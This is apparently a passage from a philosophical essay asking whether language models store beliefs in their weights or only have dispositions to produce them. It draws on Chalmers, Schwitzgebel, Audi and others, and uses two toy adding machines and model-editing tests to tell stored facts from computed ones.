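An adult believes a vast number of things, but only a few can be at the front of the mind at once, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief*. Chalmers gives the example of believing that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, which is a dispositional belief. An occurrent belief is one that someone is actively thinking, such as that France has won more medals than Australia. Chalmers would rather call this a judgment.

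Like Beckmann, Chalmers places occurrent beliefs in a network's activations and dispositional beliefs in its weights. This implies that a probe gives only indirect evidence of a dispositional belief, though neither of them draws that conclusion. When a probe decodes "plays basketball" at the name "Michael Jordan", it detects an occurrent state. We have to infer that the model had a matching belief before it processed the name.

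It can be a mistake to infer that a model believes what a probe decodes. If a prompt begins "In this story, Michael Jordan plays tennis", a probe may well decode "tennis", but the model need not have any lasting belief that he does. Chalmers treats supposing something as a different attitude from believing it, and a probe for the proposition alone doesn't show which attitude the model has.

People's judgments can also differ from their lasting beliefs. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses someone who sincerely says that all races are intellectually equal but often acts as if they were not. The person's occurrent judgment is clear, but it isn't quite right to say either that they have the dispositional belief or that they lack it. Something similar may happen in a language model, though this is an inference. If it does, a probe could read the model's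 judgment correctly and still poorly predict what the model will do on other occasions.

### What counts as explicit

Even if both weights and activations hold beliefs, they may not represent things in the same way. O'Brien and Opie (1999), in *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience*, use a classification by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which is easiest to explain with a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape:

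- **Explicit** information is on the tape now, in symbols that the computer can read.
- **Potentially explicit** information is not on the tape, but the computer could write it there.
- **Tacit** information is built into the computer's basic operations, such as how it responds to a particular symbol. The computer may have no way of writing it down.

According to O'Brien and Opie, only a stable pattern of activation in a neural network represents something explicitly. The weights store information in a potentially explicit form because they let the network produce various patterns when it receives the right cues, with every weight contributing to every pattern.

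This resembles the dispositional view, but O'Brien and Opie still describe the weights as storing information that has a causal role. On the tape computer, potentially explicit information has no effect until the computer writes it down. In a network, the weights that carry the information also process the input, so all the information is active whenever the network responds to anything. Ramsey, Stich and Garon described such networks in much the same way, but took this as a reason to deny that the networks have separate beliefs.

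O'Brien and Opie's account doesn't fit language models exactly. They wanted to explain consciousness, and they had in mind networks that settle into a stable pattern, like the eight-unit Hopfield network. A transformer instead computes each layer's activations for a token only once. O'Brien and Opie also hold that an activation pattern never represents more than one content, but the residual stream at "Jordan" can carry "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player" at once.

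A bigger problem for the question of storage is that "potentially explicit" covers anything a network can produce, whether it learned the fact or works it out when asked.

### Two machines that add

Chalmers faces the same problem with dispositional beliefs. If a system believes p, it arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so a complete list of its beliefs would never end. One solution he considers is to list only occurrent beliefs.

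The philosopher Robert Audi offered another solution in 1994, when he distinguished dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe. Most people have a dispositional belief that there are eight planets, which they can retrieve from memory. They have probably never considered whether there are fewer than 127 planets, so they have only a disposition to believe it, and would form the belief as soon as someone asked.

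Two simple machines show why this matters for probes. Each takes two digits from 0 to 9 and outputs their sum in binary.

- The look-up machine has a table of 100 sums. Given 2 and 3, it finds row 2, column 3, and copies out the entry 0101, which is binary for 5.
- The calculating machine has no table, only a circuit that adds column by column. Given 2 (0010) and 3 (0011), it starts on the right, where 0 + 1 = 1. In the next column, 1 + 1 gives 0 with 1 to carry. The carried 1 becomes the third digit, and the last column gives 0. The output is again 0101.

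A probe on the output reads "5" from both machines. Both also have a lasting disposition to output 5 when given 2 and 3, but only the look-up machine had stored that sum. So a disposition to produce the right answer isn't enough for storage.

Changing the machines reveals the difference. In the look-up machine, someone can change the entry for 2 + 3 to 6 and leave the other 99 sums alone. In the calculating machine, cutting the wire that carries the 1 changes the answer to 0001, but it also spoils every other sum that needs a carry from that column.

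If a network could have worked out a fact, a successful probe for that fact doesn't show that the network stored it. Examples include sums, the position on an Othello board, and the fact that Paris is not in Germany, which the network could infer from Paris being in France.

Arbitrary facts are different. No rule connects an invented person's name with a randomly chosen birth year, so a network that reliably gives the right years must have learned them. By the counting argument, if the 100 sums in the table were replaced with random picks from the 19 whole numbers from 0 to 18, a machine would need 100 × log2 19, or about 425 bits, to reproduce them. About 20 logic gates are enough to compute the real sums, but they would not help with the random table.

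A network can learn an arbitrary fact without storing it as a separate item. In an earlier example, a network stores whether Ann plays basketball and whether Ben's answer is the same as hers. Ben's answer is as arbitrary as Ann's and the network had to learn it, but it works the answer out each time from these two stored facts. By Audi's distinction, this looks more like a disposition to believe, although the network has lost no information about Ben.

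Audi's distinction is also harder to apply to a neural network than to the two machines. Beckmann's account of feature recall shows that we can describe the same multiplication as either retrieving an entry or combining inputs. To tell retrieval from calculation, researchers have to look at what the network could have learned from its training data and at what else changes when they edit one answer.

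### Do stored representations explain more?

Schwitzgebel thinks that having a belief is just having the right dispositions. In a blog post, *Industrial-Grade Realism about Beliefs That P* (Schwitzgebel, 2019), he compares a belief to a personality trait. If you believe there is beer in the fridge, you are disposed to go to the fridge when you want a beer, to reason as if the beer were there, and not to be surprised when you see it. On his view, you can have this belief without storing a representation of beer in the fridge, just as you can be an extravert without having an internal switch set to "E".

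Schwitzgebel's account of belief concerns a whole person's dispositions to act, think and feel. De Brigard's traces are dispositions of groups of neurons to return to a pattern, which is much closer to what a probe measures. If Schwitzgebel is right, even a perfect probe would give only indirect evidence about belief, by helping us predict what a system will do in many situations.

One reader of the post brought up GPT-2, an early language model that often contradicted itself and gave different answers depending on how someone asked. The reader wondered whether such a system has beliefs, or whether people, too, only have propensities to reply in certain ways. Schwitzgebel answered that a propensity might be enough for belief in a less demanding sense. He has since proposed a modified notion, "belief*". Chalmers notes that it leaves aside questions about consciousness.

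According to the rival position, representationalism, believing something requires a stored representation that has that content and plays the right causal role. Schwitzgebel thinks this is a risky bet on how the mind works. In the form he criticises, each representation is normally either present or absent, and a rational action results from specific beliefs and not from closely related ones. These assumptions are close to the propositional modularity that Ramsey and colleagues attributed to common sense, and Schwitzgebel thinks they fit poorly with deep learning. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, he also asks which representations are supposed to cause an action. For example, did you go to the fridge because you believed there was beer in it, or because you believed there was something to drink in the kitchen?

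Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, two critics of Schwitzgebel, argue that representations explain behavior that dispositions only describe. In a card-sorting experiment they cite, people told to pick out the spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the cards that were not diamonds and not hearts, although both groups were picking out the same cards. They explain that the second group has a more complicated representation of the task, containing "not", and must translate it before using it. A dispositionalist can say that the first group is disposed to sort quickly and the second slowly, but this just restates the result.

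They also think experiments could settle the question about the planets. Inferring something usually takes longer than retrieving it, so someone who has stored only "there are eight planets" should be slower to agree that there are fewer than 127.

Applying this test to language models is an inference, and the test would need some changes. A transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, so researchers would have to compare at which layer each answer first becomes decodable. Depth would be an imperfect guide, because a stored fact can also take several layers to appear, as athletes' sports did in Pythia.

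Schwitzgebel argues that his view better handles in-between cases, such as a person whose actions don't match their sincere statements. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that people may store inconsistent beliefs separately and use different ones in different situations. The philosopher David Lewis, for example, once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that a nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel.

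Both accounts could describe a model that can name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but can't name Pfeiffer's son, although this too is an inference. Schwitzgebel could say that the model partly believes Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother, since it has only some of the relevant dispositions. A representationalist could say that the model has stored the fact in a form it can retrieve only for some questions. The representationalist's answer is more informative, but only if researchers can find independent evidence of what the model stored.

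The card experiment is good evidence that something inside people differs between the two instructions, but it doesn't show that we should define belief in terms of that difference. Schwitzgebel accepts that stored representations might turn out to underlie our dispositions. He thinks it implausible that sentence-like representations underlie most beliefs, but his main objection is to making them part of the definition. In a comment on the 2019 post, Mandelbaum said he was open to the idea that he and Schwitzgebel don't really disagree about the nature of belief. He is more interested in whether everyday belief resembles some state that cognitive science describes. He also doesn't think deep learning is a model of the human mind at all.

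Their strongest point about networks is that two systems can behave identically and still differ in important ways. The two adding machines give the same output for every input, but nobody could predict the effect of a broken wire or a changed entry without knowing which machine it was in.

### Traces without content

Some philosophers go further than De Brigard and argue that traces have no content of any kind. Hutto and Peeters (2018), in *The Roots of Remembering*, accept most of De Brigard's description of a trace as a disposition and add that memories come into being "on the spot", without anyone retrieving stored content.

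One of Hutto and Peeters's reasons is what they call the hard problem of content. Scientists have a clear notion of information as correlation. In this sense, the number of rings in a tree carries information about its age. But Hutto and Peeters don't see how anyone could extract a correlation from the world and store it. They also think nobody has a satisfactory scientific account of how content, which can be correct or incorrect, could come from such information.

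Hutto and Peeters say the same about written notes. In a thought experiment by Chalmers and Andy Clark, a man called Otto has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook to find the Museum of Modern Art. Hutto and Peeters argue that the notebook contains only pen marks, and that reading them prompts Otto to judge correctly that the museum is on 53rd Street without retrieving that content from the page.

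Hutto and Peeters don't discuss artificial networks, so extending their argument to weights is an inference. The counting argument wouldn't refute them, because it shows only that the weights vary with the facts in the training data. But if a notebook doesn't store the address written in it, a network could fail to store content in their sense and still be as good a store as any notebook.

Their argument also applies to activations. The pattern that a probe decodes varies with an athlete's sport, just as the rings vary with the tree's age. If varying in this way isn't enough to give the weights content, it isn't enough for the activations either. So the argument doesn't support the more moderate view that the weights lack content but the pattern has it once the cue arrives. A defender of that view needs some other difference between weights and activations, such as O'Brien and Opie's claim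 that only activation patterns are explicit.

### If there is only a disposition

Michaelian and Sant'Anna, in *Memory without content?*, ask whether other theories of memory could accept that traces have no content, and conclude that some of them could. They take no position on whether Hutto and Peeters's general approach is right. Instead, they draw on an argument by the philosopher Denis Perrin, which doesn't depend on doubts about content in general:

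1. Forming a memory trace only changes the strengths of connections in a network.
2. Between the experience and the recall, there is therefore only a disposition to produce a representation with a certain content.
3. If there is only a disposition, no content is stored.

Perrin compares remembering to doing a jigsaw puzzle and then an identical one from another box. Practice makes you faster the second time, even though you use none of the pieces from the first box. In the same way, an experience could help produce a later memory without passing on any of its content.

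An obvious objection to the third step is that a disposition to produce a certain content thereby carries that content. Michaelian and Sant'Anna mention this objection and say the obvious response is that the issue is storage, and a disposition isn't the sort of thing that could store content. That response is close to repeating the third step, though they add that defending it is not their aim.

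The look-up machine is a counterexample to the third step. Between uses, its table is just an arrangement of electric charges that disposes the machine to output 5 when someone enters 2 and 3. If being such an arrangement ruled out storage, no computer would store anything.

Perrin could reply that the table has a separate entry for each sum, while a network has no such entries. Michaelian and Sant'Anna say that, if Perrin is right, traces can have content only if they are local, meaning that each item has its own place. But separate places may not be necessary. In the earlier example of a layer with two weights, Jordan's sport and Williams's depended on the same weights, yet either could be removed without losing the other. Separate effects seem to be what matters, and items that share weights can have them.

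The jigsaw comparison is also incomplete, because the second box supplies every piece of the second puzzle, whereas the prompt "Michael Jordan plays" doesn't supply "basketball". The network may already have this piece, since it produces the same pattern for many other players, but something must still connect that pattern with Jordan. If his sport is one of three equally common ones, choosing the right one takes about 1.6 bits (log2 3), and the network has to keep that information between prompts.

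### What depends on words and what does not

Some of this disagreement is verbal. Chalmers thinks there are several notions of belief (belief1, belief2 and so on), and that disputes over which one is really belief are at least partly about words. Whether a system has a state of a given kind can still be a substantive question.

"Stored content" seems to work the same way. Suppose two researchers agree about what a network learned, which edits change its answers, and how it responds to every cue. One says that it stores the fact that Jordan plays basketball, and the other says that it only has a disposition to produce the pattern for "plays basketball". Both expect the network to behave identically, so no further experiment would settle their disagreement.

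They could disagree about more than words if they had not yet established those facts. The two adding machines show that the relevant properties don't always go together:

| | Look-up machine | Calculating machine |
|---|---|---|
| Separability: can someone change the answer to 2 + 3 alone? | Yes | Not by cutting the carry wire |
| Persistence: does the machine keep its ability between uses? | Yes | Yes |
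| Stability across cues: does the change to 2 + 3 also affect 3 + 2? | No | Yes |

A machine that looks up sums in a table stores each one in the fullest sense, but its answer to 2 + 3 can change without its answer to 3 + 2 changing. In a machine that calculates sums, the two answers change together even though neither is stored. Consistent answers to different cues are therefore evidence of storage only if the fact is arbitrary, so that the network couldn't have worked it out.

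Researchers can test all three properties in a trained network without first agreeing on a definition of storage. To test separability, they can edit Jordan's sport and check whether the model still gets his nationality and other athletes' sports right. Persistence is trivial while the weights stay fixed, so they can test it by training the model on something else and checking whether it can still name his sport. To test stability, they can change the model's answer for his name and then ask again using his nickname, "Air Jordan". If that answer changes too, defenders of storage can say that both names lead to one stored fact, while defenders of dispositions can say that both trigger the same disposition. If it doesn't change, both sides should accept that the network has a separate link for each name.
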